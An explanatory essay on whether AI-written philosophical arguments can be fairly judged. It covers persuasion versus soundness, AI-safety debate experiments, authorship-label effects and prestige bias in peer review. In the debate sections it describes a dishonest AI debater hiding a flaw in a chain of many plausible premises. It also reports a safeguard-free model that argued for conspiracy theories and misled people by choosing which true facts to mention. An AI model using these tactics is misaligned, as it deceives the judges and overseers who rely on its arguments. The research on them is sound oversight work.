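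Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, compared how persuasive debaters were with how well they argued. They ran 192 debates between humans and language models on a British political topic. Crowdworkers made 9,702 comparisons of persuasiveness, and the researchers used a formal system based on argumentation theory to determine who had won on the logic. The models dominated the crowd's ranking but did much worse on the formal one, where humans remained competitive. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) similarly found models that could sway an audience but failed to show that they understood the quality of an argument or whether a premise had support. Stronger models may well close this gap, but a philosopher can't tell from a reply's fluency whether the model that wrote it has done so.

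If both speakers were equally fluent, doing better in an argument might still be some evidence that a position is sound, because a speaker's failure to answer an objection would be harder to blame on a lack of polish.

### Debate between AI systems

Since 2018, AI safety researchers have studied debates in which two systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge picks a winner, hoping that a false claim is harder to defend against an equally able opponent. In a 2024 experiment, Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a story that the judge could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they answered without help. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy, so persuasive force can favour the truth when both sides are persuasive.

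Later results are less uniform. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to judge claims about unfamiliar technologies. About half of the participants started with a mistaken general belief. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised participants' accuracy from 41% to 58%. Accuracy was about 50% after they questioned a single copy that defended an assigned answer. Debate didn't reliably help weaker AI models acting as judges.

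The organisers sent out one essay, which is closer to the single-advocate setup than to the debate. They could set up a debate by commissioning an opponent to attack the essay. But Khan and colleagues' debaters could quote a text that settled the question and that the judge couldn't see. According to Carro and colleagues' survey of earlier work, debate doesn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters have no such private information, and one study found that it helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The panel is supposed to help find out whether AI systems are better than philosophers at this on conceptual questions.

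### Arguments too tangled to refute

Debate also relies on the honest side being able to find the flaw in the other side's argument. Beth Barnes, writing in 2020 about experiments with human debaters, described how a dishonest debater can prevent this by building an argument from many plausible steps. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but not know which step fails, so the judge sees an argument and an opponent who cannot say what is wrong with it.

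Suppose the system supports its premise about claims with 100 smaller premises, each 99% likely to be true. If they are independent, the probability that all are true is only about 37%. Yet a reviewer who examines them one at a time will have good reason to accept each, and an opponent who challenges one at random will usually pick a true one. The judge also cannot simply reject long arguments, because some correct ones are long.

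Lean could confirm that the 100 premises entail the conclusion, but the reviewer would still have to judge all 100. To help with this kind of problem, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues have proposed a form of debate in which one system breaks a claim into parts and another estimates each part's probability. Using it in philosophy would require trustworthy probabilities for contested premises. A panel could more easily limit the number of premises and let reviewers answer "I found no flaw, but I couldn't check all of it" instead of "I accept it".

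### Arguing for both sides

Organisers can measure persuasive force without knowing which conclusion is right. Suppose they ask the same system for a second essay, arguing that promises lapse when the promisee dies, and send each philosopher one of the two at random. Of those who read the first essay, 70% accept its argument, compared with 65% for the second.

The two arguments can't both be sound, because their conclusions contradict each other. So reviewers accepted at least one unsound argument at least 65% of the time. If the first argument is sound, the ratio of their acceptance rate for the sound argument to their rate for the unsound one is 70/65, or 1.08. If the second is sound, the ratio is 65/70, or 0.93. Either way, their endorsements are almost no evidence of which side is right. This comparison partly makes up for the lack of an answer key, because it doesn't require anyone to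 decide what we owe the dead.

A lopsided result is harder to interpret. If 70% of reviewers accept the first argument and only 20% accept the second, they aren't simply agreeing with whichever side they read. But they may already have believed that promises to the dead are binding, or share a supervisor who did. The test is therefore better at detecting worthless agreement than at confirming that agreement is well founded.

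The closest thing to a full trial used conspiracy theories, because researchers could check the claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a theory they were unsure about. In the first, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards argued for or against the theory. On average, belief moved toward the side the model argued, rising by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and falling by 12.1 when it argued against. The sizes of these two changes did not differ significantly, although a fact-checking system classed 91% of the theories as false.

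The truth had some advantage that the averages did not show. Belief moved by 40 points or more in 16% of people who heard the case against their theory, but in 7% of those who heard the case for it. Organisers should therefore look at how many philosophers change their minds completely, as well as at the average change. In another experiment, instructing the model to use only accurate claims reduced the effect of arguing for a conspiracy to 4.6 points, while arguing against one still moved people by 11. Even so, the model could mislead people by selecting which mostly true statements to mention. An essay on promises could do the same by discussing debts and leaving out the Sunday visits.

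The two essays also need to be equally skilful, which is difficult to arrange. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe, so organisers could mistake the effect of a system's own leanings for an advantage of the true position. Some models won't argue the other side at all. When Costello and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracies, it argued against them in most cases. But organisers shouldn't try to make the essays equally persuasive through revision, because the true position may be easier to argue for, and the test is meant to detect that difference. They can instead use the same instructions, length and number of drafts for both essays, and repeat the test with a system from another company.

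A split result needn't reflect badly on the philosophers. If one essay contains a good consideration that a reader hadn't thought of, she ought to become more confident in its conclusion, and a colleague who read the opposing essay ought to move the other way. But the split still counts against their endorsements as evidence, because what each of them accepted depended on which essay they were given.

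A third group could read both essays, in random order. If philosophers who read only one essay adopt its position, but most of those who read both prefer the same essay, then its argument has at least held up against a competent opposing case. Anna's endorsement would mean more after she had read the case against the position, and Bernard would have to learn what the second premise is.

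## How AI-authorship labels change ratings of arguments and moral advice

Suppose the organisers divide a list of philosophers into two groups at random. They send both groups the essay on promises, with identical wording, but tell one group that Claude wrote it and the other that a philosopher did. If the first group endorses the argument less often, and chance can't explain the gap, the cause must be what the organisers said about the author. The label effect is the change in a text's rating that comes only from what readers are told about who or what wrote it.

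Comparing ratings of an AI's essay with ratings of a philosopher's can't isolate the effect of an AI-authorship label, because the essays will also differ in length, style and argument. Researchers made this comparison in the best-known experiments on AI and moral reasoning, so they learned about the texts but not about the effect of labels.

### The moral Turing test and the newspaper ethicist

Allen and colleagues proposed a moral Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine's moral reasoning from a person's. A machine could fail by reasoning noticeably better than people do, so they also suggested a comparative version in which the judge picks the better answer without trying to identify its author.

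Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran versions of both the comparative and the original test with GPT-4. Their 286 American participants read ten pairs of short passages about whether an act was wrong, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair, and a student in an introductory philosophy course had written the other. GPT-4 passed the comparative test, since participants preferred its passages on seven of ten measures, including intelligence, trustworthiness and how much they agreed with the passage. They had no clear preference on compassion. Only seven people suspected that a machine had written any of the passages. But once the researchers revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair, 80% of participants identified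 it in more than half of the pairs, so GPT-4 failed the original test.

The students were beginners, although the researchers had picked the best of their answers. GPT-4's passages were also about a quarter longer on average. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to style.

In a study published in 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' moral dilemmas in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Nine hundred online volunteers rated advice on 50 dilemmas without knowing which advice was whose. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, and The Decoder reports no significant difference on nuance. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such results should be treated with caution, given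 how difficult the column's questions are. The ratings show that GPT-4o could give moral advice that lay readers liked, which is evidence of its persuasiveness and perhaps of its reasoning ability.

### Separating the text from the label

Researchers can measure the effects of content and label in one experiment by varying a text's true source and its stated source independently. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 people rated advice written by a language model or a person and labelled as AI or human regardless of its true source. The model's texts scored 4.05 for quality and the human ones 3.46, a difference of about 0.6. Texts labelled as human scored 3.91 and those labelled as AI 3.60, a difference of about 0.3. If all the labels had been truthful, the AI label would have offset about half of the model's advantage. The researchers would have seen a gap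 of roughly 0.3 and might have concluded that the model wrote only slightly better advice.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, returned to Appiah's column and compared his advice with GPT-4's on 20 dilemmas. They showed the model one of his replies so that its style would resemble his. In a pilot, readers who didn't know the sources chose the AI's advice as more useful 57% of the time. The pilot included a panel of academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. The eleven who made this direct choice preferred the AI's advice 55.5% of the time, which is too close to an even split to mean much in so small a group.

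The main experiment had 642 lay participants in three groups. The first saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI 27.4% of the time. The second group read both pieces of advice with truthful labels and found the AI's more useful 46.8% of the time. The third group read the same advice without labels and found the AI's more useful 53.7% of the time. The labels therefore lowered the AI's share by about seven percentage points. The larger difference between the first and second groups is harder to interpret because they answered different questions.

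Even the seven points may not reflect only distrust of machines, since the labels also told readers that the other advice came from the newspaper's expert. Porter and Machery's poetry experiment has the same problem. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) points out in a reanalysis that their human label also named a known poet, and a famous name can raise ratings by itself.

### Quality, trust and agreement

An AI-authorship label can change how good readers think a text is, how far they trust its author, or whether they accept its conclusion, and any of these can change without the others. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, measured all three with everyday dilemmas. In one that is close to the essay's subject, a man has agreed to sell his uncle a laptop for $200, then finds that he could get $300 online, and the question is whether he should keep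 his word.

GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice to act selfishly and four to act unselfishly. Each of the 189 British participants read one of the two sets, which the researchers attributed either to ChatGPT or to "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". The selfish advice made answers about 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale. The label had no detectable effect on this shift or on how good participants thought the advice was. But participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100), and as more trustworthy when the advice was to act unselfishly.

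Larger experiments on agreement have given conflicting results. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The arguments shifted opinions by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The shift was only about one point larger among participants who thought a human expert had written the arguments than among those who thought an "expert AI model" had, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The labels also had no detectable effect on how accurate participants judged the arguments to be.

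In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, however, the label had a large effect. People debated a conspiracy theory with a chatbot that ran on the same instructions throughout. When they believed they were talking to a person, such as a journalist or a social worker in training, their confidence in the theory fell by 13.8 points more than in a control group. When they knew it was an AI, their confidence fell by about 8 points more than in the control group. The label may have mattered more here because people were having a conversation rather than reading a written message, but the two experiments differed in many other ways. Gallegos and colleagues also collected their data in 2024, when people had less experience of AI than they have now.

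The evidence leans towards AI labels lowering trust, but the results are mixed. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which disclosing AI use lowered trust. But *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, a review of 47 studies of journalism, found mostly null or conditional effects on both trust and credibility. In *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source*, 774 people read texts with either an AI label or no stated source, and the 0.17-point difference in trust was not statistically significant.

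An endorsement is a kind of agreement, so even if a survey shows that philosophers distrust AI, the organisers can't infer that they will reject its arguments. And if labelling an argument as AI-written doesn't change reviewers' ratings, the organisers can't infer that the reviewers assessed it independently. In a later experiment, Landes and colleagues had 663 people answer a dilemma, chat with an AI adviser, and answer again after reading its recommendation to take the selfish option. Some participants read good reasons for the recommendation, while others read only a restatement of the dilemma, padded to the same length. The good reasons were no more persuasive than the restatement. A third group read absurd reasons, including that a laptop might become sentient and resent being sold for $200, and these pushed people away from the selfish option.

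Landes and colleagues conclude that people follow advice when it seems good enough, without really weighing the reasons. If that is right, participants in the first experiment may have ignored the label because they would have followed any adviser who sounded sensible. Philosophers reading a 3,000-word essay may well take more care, but the organisers would need evidence of that besides the lack of a label effect.

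### Labels and the detection of bad arguments

For a panel, a change in the average rating matters less than a change in how well reviewers tell sound arguments from unsound ones. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) comes closest to testing this. Participants rated how logical comments were, some of which contained fallacies. Among the 415 people who correctly remembered the label they had seen, fallacious comments scored 2.35 with no label, 2.48 with an AI label and 3.35 with a human label. People rated fallacious comments below the others under every label, but the gap was much smaller under the human one.

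Readers judged fallacies labelled as AI-written about as they judged unlabelled ones, but they were more lenient towards fallacies attributed to a human. If a human label had the same kind of effect on the imagined reviewer, raising her endorsement rate for unsound arguments from 35% to 50% without changing her rate for sound ones, her discriminating power would drop from 2 to 1.4. Telling her truthfully that an AI wrote the essay might then be better than letting her assume that a colleague did.

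An AI label could also make her reject some arguments without reading them. If she did this to a fifth of all arguments with that label and assessed the rest as usual, she would endorse 56% of sound arguments and 28% of unsound ones. She would still endorse sound arguments at twice the rate of unsound ones, so each endorsement would be as strong evidence as before, though there would be fewer of them. Her rejections would be weaker evidence. A rejection used to multiply the odds that an argument was sound by 0.46, and it would now multiply them by 0.44/0.72, or 0.61. Deference to the AI has the opposite effect, weakening endorsements as evidence but not rejections. Organisers who know which way their reviewers lean therefore know which verdicts to take more seriously.

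Reviewers who consult a language model may introduce a stronger bias toward work labeled as human than they have themselves. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people and 13 AI models chose between human and AI versions of literary passages. The researchers sometimes swapped the labels, so that the AI's version appeared as the human's. The swap made people 13.7 percentage points more likely to choose the AI's version, and the models 34.3 points more likely. Without labels, the models chose the AI's version 49.4% of the time. The bias was about as large when the label read "written by an award-winning AI". The study tested literary style, and models may not show the same bias when judging philosophical arguments, but a philosopher who tells a model who wrote an essay before asking for its opinion risks biasing the answer.

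### Three years with sixteen philosophers

No experiment seems to have tested how AI-authorship labels affect philosophers' ratings. The closest is a three-year study that Weinberg describes, which Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025) report in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* The participants, recruited through social media, ranged from undergraduates to professors of philosophy. Each year from 2023 to 2025, they wrote questions that they thought would best separate human answers from AI ones. A new version of GPT answered all of them, and 11 other philosophers answered one each. The participants then scored the anonymised answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities they had chosen themselves, including rigour, depth and originality.

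In 2023, the AI's answers averaged 2.85 and the philosophers' 3.45. In 2024, the scores were nearly level, at 3.75 and 3.82. In 2025, the AI's answers were ahead by 4.35 to 3.91 and scored higher on every quality, including originality (3.8 against 3.6). Ratings of the human answers also rose each year, so the participants may have become more generous, but that alone wouldn't explain how the AI went from 0.6 points behind to 0.4 ahead.

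In yearly interviews, the same people's opinions of AI in general took a different course. In 2023, one dismissed ChatGPT as "a sophisticated parrot". A year later, most had found it useful for jobs such as collecting definitions. By 2025, one said it was better than some students at constructing syllogisms and spotting fallacies. By then they had also drawn a sharper boundary around genuine philosophy, claiming that it requires questioning the framework of a problem and that it grows out of experiences, such as confusion and suffering, that an AI does not have.

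Weinberg wonders whether the philosophers were shifting their standards. The researchers suggest, more charitably, that the study made participants think harder about what they value in philosophy, and Weinberg allows that both may be partly true. The participants may also have been consistent. If philosophy requires the writer to be personally committed to what she says, as Kaufman seems to think, then no score for an anonymous text could measure that commitment. But originality was among the qualities participants said AI lacked, and they gave AI higher marks for it when they couldn't see the label.

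The gap between the scores and the interviews suggests that a label could matter to these readers. A philosopher who believes AI can't be original may look for originality less charitably when she knows an AI wrote the text. The gap isn't itself a label effect, though, because nobody in the study scored the same answer under two labels.

A study this small can show that a combination of attitudes exists, but not how common it is. If 12 of 16 randomly sampled philosophers held some view, the share in the whole profession could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 93%. The 16 in this study were volunteers, and only 12 or 14 of them remained in 2025 (the paper's text and table give different numbers). Meng and colleagues report no significance tests. Since each philosopher in the comparison group answered only one question a year, two or three weak answers could have lowered the human average noticeably.

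### Aversion to algorithms and over-trust in them

Well before language models could write essays, psychologists had found that people sometimes trust forecasts and advice less when they come from a machine, and sometimes more. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. Logg, Minson and Moore, in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), asked people to make estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then gave them advice. People gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. This is over-trust only if they give the advice more weight than the algorithm's record deserves, as Carla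 may have done when she took the AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a reason to trust it on a premise about claims.

Which tendency prevails seems to depend on several things, including the subject and what readers have seen the system do. According to Meincke and colleagues' summary of earlier research, people generally trust algorithms with objective, data-driven decisions but hesitate to trust them with moral ones. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants avoided the model after seeing it fail, whereas many of Meincke and colleagues' participants viewed the AI's advice more favourably once they could read it.

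But seeing an AI fail may lower people's trust in it without making them less likely to agree with it. In another of Landes and colleagues' experiments, one group first put questions to an AI that gave useless answers, while a second group received sensible ones. Asked how to handle a group project in which others weren't doing their share, the useless AI recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. The first group rated the AI as much less trustworthy than the second group did, but when it later advised both groups on a dilemma, its advice changed their minds about equally.

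Readers also differ in how they respond to AI labels. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, showed 254 people very short stories with a human label, an AI label or no label, and found no reliable average effect on enjoyment, creativity or originality. However, people who liked AI were more willing to recommend the stories when they had an AI label, but not when they had a human label. Logg and colleagues found that experts gave an algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made the experts' estimates less accurate.

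Most of this suggests that philosophers would currently mark AI down, because many of the questions are moral, the reviewers are experts, and AI has few acknowledged successes in the field. But these conditions could change quickly. Philosophers can see that AI has solved famous problems in mathematics, and philosophical arguments, such as those about what we owe the dead, seldom fail as visibly as forecasts do. Philosophers may therefore read about many AI successes and see few clear failures, which is roughly the opposite of the experience that produced aversion in the forecasting experiments.

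Anecdotal evidence already suggests a change. Kaufman complains that philosophers in "some of our fanciest places", who have two dozen colleagues to talk to, prefer to work "alone in a room with Claude or ChatGPT". He is a critic and offers no figures, but if he is right about even some of these philosophers, they would treat Claude's name on an essay as a recommendation.

### Why a fixed correction fails

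If organisers measure the label effect once and adjust all later results for it, the adjustment can become wrong as opinion changes. Suppose an AI label lowers the endorsement rate by seven percentage points, as it lowered the preference for AI advice in Meincke and colleagues' experiment. Reviewers who would endorse 42% of the system's arguments without a label endorse 35% with one, so the organisers add seven points to every result. If opinion shifts over the next few years and the label instead raises the rate by seven points, to 49%, the organisers will report 56%, which is 14 points too high, when the unadjusted figure would have been only seven points too high.

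They could update the figure every year, but an average can also hide biases that cancel out. If 42% of philosophers endorsed anything by a leading AI system and the other 58% refused all of it, the endorsement rate with a label would be 42%, the same as without one. The measured label effect would then be zero, and no correction would seem necessary. But the ratio would be 1 because nobody would be checking anything, and adding or subtracting points couldn't change that.

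The organisers would have to test a particular panel to find out how a label affects it. They could do this without lying by telling a random half of the reviewers that an AI wrote the essay and telling the others nothing. But if each reviewer gives one yes-or-no verdict, they would need about 750 philosophers in each half to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a drop from 42% to 35%. Ten reviewers are far too few to estimate the effect, so the practical choice is between hiding the source from everyone and accepting a bias of unknown size and direction.

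## How author prestige changes peer review

There is much more evidence on how expert reviewers respond to a human author's reputation. Researchers have been testing this since at least the early 1980s, and most of their experiments compare single-blind with double-blind review. In single-blind review, the reviewers know who wrote the paper, but the author doesn't know who reviewed it. In double-blind review, neither knows who the other is. *No Peeking* (Ballantyne and Celniker 2024) also describes triple-blind review, which hides the author's identity from the editors too. The philosophy journal *Ergo* uses it and warns potential reviewers by email that the paper might be their own.

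### Identical papers under different names

Peters and Ceci (1982), in *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, resubmitted 12 articles by psychologists at prestigious American departments to the journals that had published them 18 to 32 months earlier. They replaced the authors with invented ones at places such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential". Three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions, which left nine articles under review. The journals rejected eight of them, in many cases for "serious methodological flaws".

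Peters and Ceci's experiment can't show whether the original names had got the articles published, because it had no comparison group of articles resubmitted under their real authors' names. These journals rejected about 80% of submissions, so if their decisions had been a lottery, about seven of the nine articles would have been rejected the second time under any name. If the journals had been as consistent as the NeurIPS committees, which accepted about half of each other's choices, the chance of eight or more rejections would have been only 2%. So either the names mattered or these journals were less consistent than NeurIPS.

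Kanu Okike and colleagues invented a manuscript about communication during surgery, attributed it to two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, and had an orthopaedics journal send it to 119 reviewers with or without the names. Of the reviewers who saw the names, 87% recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who didn't (Medical Xpress, *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige*, 2016). The manuscript contained five deliberate errors, and both groups found about the same number. In an interview, Okike put that number at less than one on average (Retraction Watch, *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities*, 2016). So the reviewers who saw the names don't seem to have read the manuscript less carefully.

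The largest effect comes from a finance study, *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022). It used a paper written by two of the researchers, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics in 2002, and Inoua was an early-career researcher at the same institute. A journal sent the manuscript to reviewers with Smith's name alone, Inoua's alone, or no name. The invitations to these three groups named neither man, so the names couldn't influence who agreed to review.

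Among the 313 reports, 23% recommended rejection when the manuscript carried Smith's name, 48% when it carried no name, and 65% when it carried Inoua's. The shares recommending acceptance or only minor revision were 59%, 24% and 10%, respectively. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave higher marks on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions and whether the figures and tables were appropriate. A laureate's name might help predict how much attention a paper will attract, but it has no bearing on the quality of the paper's figures and tables.

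The reviewers had nothing to gain by flattering Smith, since he would never learn who they were. Huber and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which people extend a good impression of someone to whatever that person produces. Highly cited reviewers responded to the names in much the same way as those with few citations. But the experiment used a single manuscript of middling appeal, and the names might have mattered less for a clearly excellent or very poor paper.

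### Trials with real submissions

Experiments on a range of ordinary submissions have generally found smaller effects. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, assigned each of 500 papers at a web-search conference to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't. Controlling for quality, as measured by the second pair's scores, a famous author multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by 1.63, a top university by 1.58 and a top company, such as Google or Microsoft, by 2.10. A top company's name helped about as much as an improvement of 0.92 standard deviations in measured quality.

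These multipliers may reflect more than prestige. Reviewers bid for the papers they wanted, and those who could see names may have chosen papers by authors they already admired. The measure of quality was also rough, since the scores of two blinded reviewers correlated at only 0.38. If famous authors write better papers than those scores indicated, part of the 1.63 multiplier is a response to quality. However, Tomkins and colleagues think the effect may be larger than measured, because both groups of reviewers downloaded manuscripts without names on them.

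Other trials found little or no prestige bias. Okike cites several randomised studies from 1998 in which medical reviewers showed no bias towards authors they could identify. In Rebecca Blank's trial at the *American Economic Review*, published in 1991, hiding names made no significant difference to acceptance for authors at the highest- or lowest-ranked institutions, though authors at mid-ranked institutions did better when reviewers could see their names.

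*Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions* (Fox, Meyer and Aimé, 2023) reports a much larger trial, covering 3,739 manuscripts at the journal *Functional Ecology*. First authors from richer countries benefited when reviewers knew who they were. Hiding names had no effect on differences between men and women, according to The Bookseller's *British Ecological Society to transition to anonymous peer review*. *Editors Are Biased Too* (Srivastava, Bernardino and colleagues, 2024) reanalyses the data and finds bias among the journal's editors, even after allowing for the reviewers' bias and the papers' quality. It recommends triple-blind review. The organisers of a philosophy panel are in the editors' position, because they choose the reviewers and decide what to conclude from their verdicts.

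In a trial with 530 conference submissions, Timothy Pleskac and colleagues found that reviewers who saw authors' names favoured senior co-authors. This preference mattered less than ordinary disagreement among reviewers. "Our biggest surprise was the noise," Pleskac says in INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025). According to the journal article, *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same under blinded and unblinded review.

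A panel should still worry more about the author's name than these results suggest. A famous name pushes every reviewer who sees it in the same direction, whereas unrelated mistakes tend to cancel out as a panel grows. This shared bias may also make the panel look more reliable. Information Matters' *Does Double-Blind Peer Review Reduce Bias?* (2022) describes a study in which reviewers disagreed with one another more when they couldn't see the authors' names. The study counts this as a loss of reliability, but any agreement that came from a shared response to names was not evidence about the papers.

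### How much a name weakens an endorsement

At the finance journal, 93% of papers that survive the first round of review are eventually published, so any recommendation other than "reject" is close to acceptance. Reviewers made such a recommendation 77% of the time when the manuscript carried Smith's name, 52% when it carried no name and 35% when it carried Inoua's. The text was identical, so the name alone made a non-reject recommendation 2.2 times as likely under Smith's name as under Inoua's. For comparison, the imagined reviewer of the argument about promises endorses sound arguments only twice as often as unsound ones.

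A single manuscript can't reveal anyone's discriminating power. But the results can be applied to the imagined reviewer by assuming that a name multiplies her odds of endorsing an argument by the same factor whether or not it is sound. Compared with no name, Smith's name multiplied the odds of passing by about 3.2 and Inoua's by about 0.49. (In Okike's experiment, the two presidents' names multiplied the odds of a recommendation to accept by about 3.1.) Her verdicts would then change as follows:

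| Name on the argument | Endorses if sound | Endorses if unsound | Ratio for an endorsement | Ratio for a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laureate | 88.2% | 63.2% | 1.4 | 0.32 |
| None | 70.0% | 35.0% | 2.0 | 0.46 |
| Unknown author | 53.5% | 21.0% | 2.5 | 0.59 |

If a reviewer is swayed by prestige, her endorsement of a laureate's argument is weak evidence that it is sound, because she endorses most of his unsound arguments too. Her refusal to endorse it is stronger evidence than usual that it is unsound, because she refused despite his name. When the author is unknown, her endorsement is stronger evidence than her refusal.

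If eight of ten such reviewers endorse the laureate's argument, and their mistakes are unrelated apart from the name's effect, their combined ratio is about 1.5, which raises the chance that the argument is sound from 20% to 27%. Organisers who didn't account for the name would use the earlier ratio of 55 and report 93%. With the smaller multiplier of 1.63 for famous authors at the web-search conference, the ratio for one endorsement would fall from 2 to about 1.7.

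### Is prestige evidence of quality?

A defender of single-blind review could say that reputations are informative, so a reviewer who can't see the author's name lacks relevant evidence. Ballantyne and Celniker consider a simple version of this defence. If 95% of an author's past papers are good, and a reviewer is less reliable than that at telling good papers from bad ones, the reviewer will do better by trusting the author's record than her own reading.

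They accept this in principle but doubt that reviewers can use it. Unlike two widgets from one machine, a researcher's next paper may differ from the last in topic, methods and collaborators. Researchers may also lower their standards after a promotion. And a list of publications leaves out the papers that failed, so it makes the author look more reliable than she is.

Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, tested whether names help reviewers recognise good work. Each of 657 submissions to a computational neuroscience conference went to two reviewers who saw the authors' names and two who didn't. Five years later, papers from top-20 institutions averaged about 33 citations, compared with 20 for papers from lower-ranked institutions, so an author's affiliation was of some use in predicting citations. Yet the reviewers who saw names predicted citations no better than those who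 didn't. One might have expected the names to help, since citations may themselves favour well-known authors.

Reviewers also seem to have used authors' names for purposes other than judging quality. Hiding the names reduced the gap between students' and senior researchers' scores by more than 60%, and the students' papers did not attract significantly fewer citations. Uchida attributes much of the gap to reviewers' expectations about who would give a good talk, which may be a sensible concern for a conference but has no bearing on whether a paper is right.

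The result is limited because the reviewers read two-page summaries and because citations measure a paper's influence more directly than its soundness. Some authors' names would probably help a reviewer. In those cases someone should use that information, though not necessarily the reviewer.

Forensic scientists face a similar choice. A fingerprint examiner who learns that the suspect has confessed may be right more often if she takes the confession into account. But the court already knows about the confession and wants to know what the fingerprints add. Sikorski and Gebharter (2025), in *The Criminalist’s Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence*, argue that such cases refute the principle that one should consider all relevant information when drawing a conclusion. Thompson (2023) explains that an examiner needs information that helps her judge how probable the evidence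 is under each competing hypothesis. A confession doesn't help with this because it doesn't affect how often two different fingers leave similar prints.

The same reasoning applies to the author with the 95% record. The imagined reviewer judges about 70% of this author's arguments correctly when she doesn't know who wrote them. If she knows the record and reasons well, she should call them all sound, even when she thinks she has found a flaw, because her own judgment is wrong too often to outweigh the record. She will then be right 95% of the time, but the editor will learn nothing about any particular argument from her verdict.

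An editor who knows an author's track record can avoid double-counting it by collecting verdicts from reviewers who don't know who the author is, then factoring in the record once. If four of these reviewers independently reject an argument, its chance of being sound drops from 95% to 46%. Four reviewers who each took the record into account would all have approved it. The editor can also allow for the possibility that a brilliant author's mistakes are harder to find.

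### An AI system as the famous author

The experiments suggest that if philosophers come to regard an AI system as they regard a laureate, many will approve its arguments more readily when its name is attached. Expertise may not prevent this deference, and the organisers may see no sign of it in the reports, since Okike's two groups found equally few errors. On moral questions, though, an AI's standing may still be closer to Inoua's than to Smith's.

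The author's name can also affect who agrees to review. In Huber and colleagues' experiment, 39% of people who replied to an invitation naming Smith agreed to review, compared with 31% when the invitation named no author. Reviewers who accepted after seeing Inoua's name in the invitation judged his paper less harshly than those who first saw his name on the manuscript. An invitation to assess "an argument by Claude" might likewise attract enthusiasts or people hoping to find fault with it.

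One difference is that a laureate writes a limited number of papers, while one AI system may write thousands. Suppose a system writes 1,000 arguments, of which 200 are sound, and one reviewer reads each. If the reviewers see no author's name, they endorse 140 sound arguments and 280 unsound ones. With a name as influential as Smith's, they endorse about 36 more sound arguments and 226 more unsound ones. Across many human authors, some reputations will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel out. But if one AI system's reputation is too high, the error affects everything it writes.

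But scale also makes the system's record easier to measure. A fixed version of a model, run with fixed instructions, resembles Ballantyne and Celniker's widget machine more than any researcher does. Organisers can keep everything it writes, including the failures, and have experts check a random sample for flaws they can agree on. The rate of flaws in that sample would give whoever combines the reviews a better starting figure than an impression of the system's brilliance.

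They would have to repeat the measurement for each new version, because a company can change a model without changing its name. They would also need to know how the arguments were chosen. A laureate who doubts a paper can decide not to submit it, and risks their reputation if they do. But someone who asks an AI system to defend promises to the dead will usually get an essay whether or not a good defence exists.

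## Source-blinded review and its limits

In source-blinded review, the reviewers aren't told whether a human or an AI wrote each essay. Hiding this is harder than hiding a laureate's name, which editors can delete from the title page, because the prose may reveal that an AI wrote it. Reviewers who know they are testing an AI will also assume it wrote everything unless some of the essays are by humans. The organisers therefore need to mix in human essays and check whether the reviewers could tell them from the AI's.

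### Matching and disguising the essays

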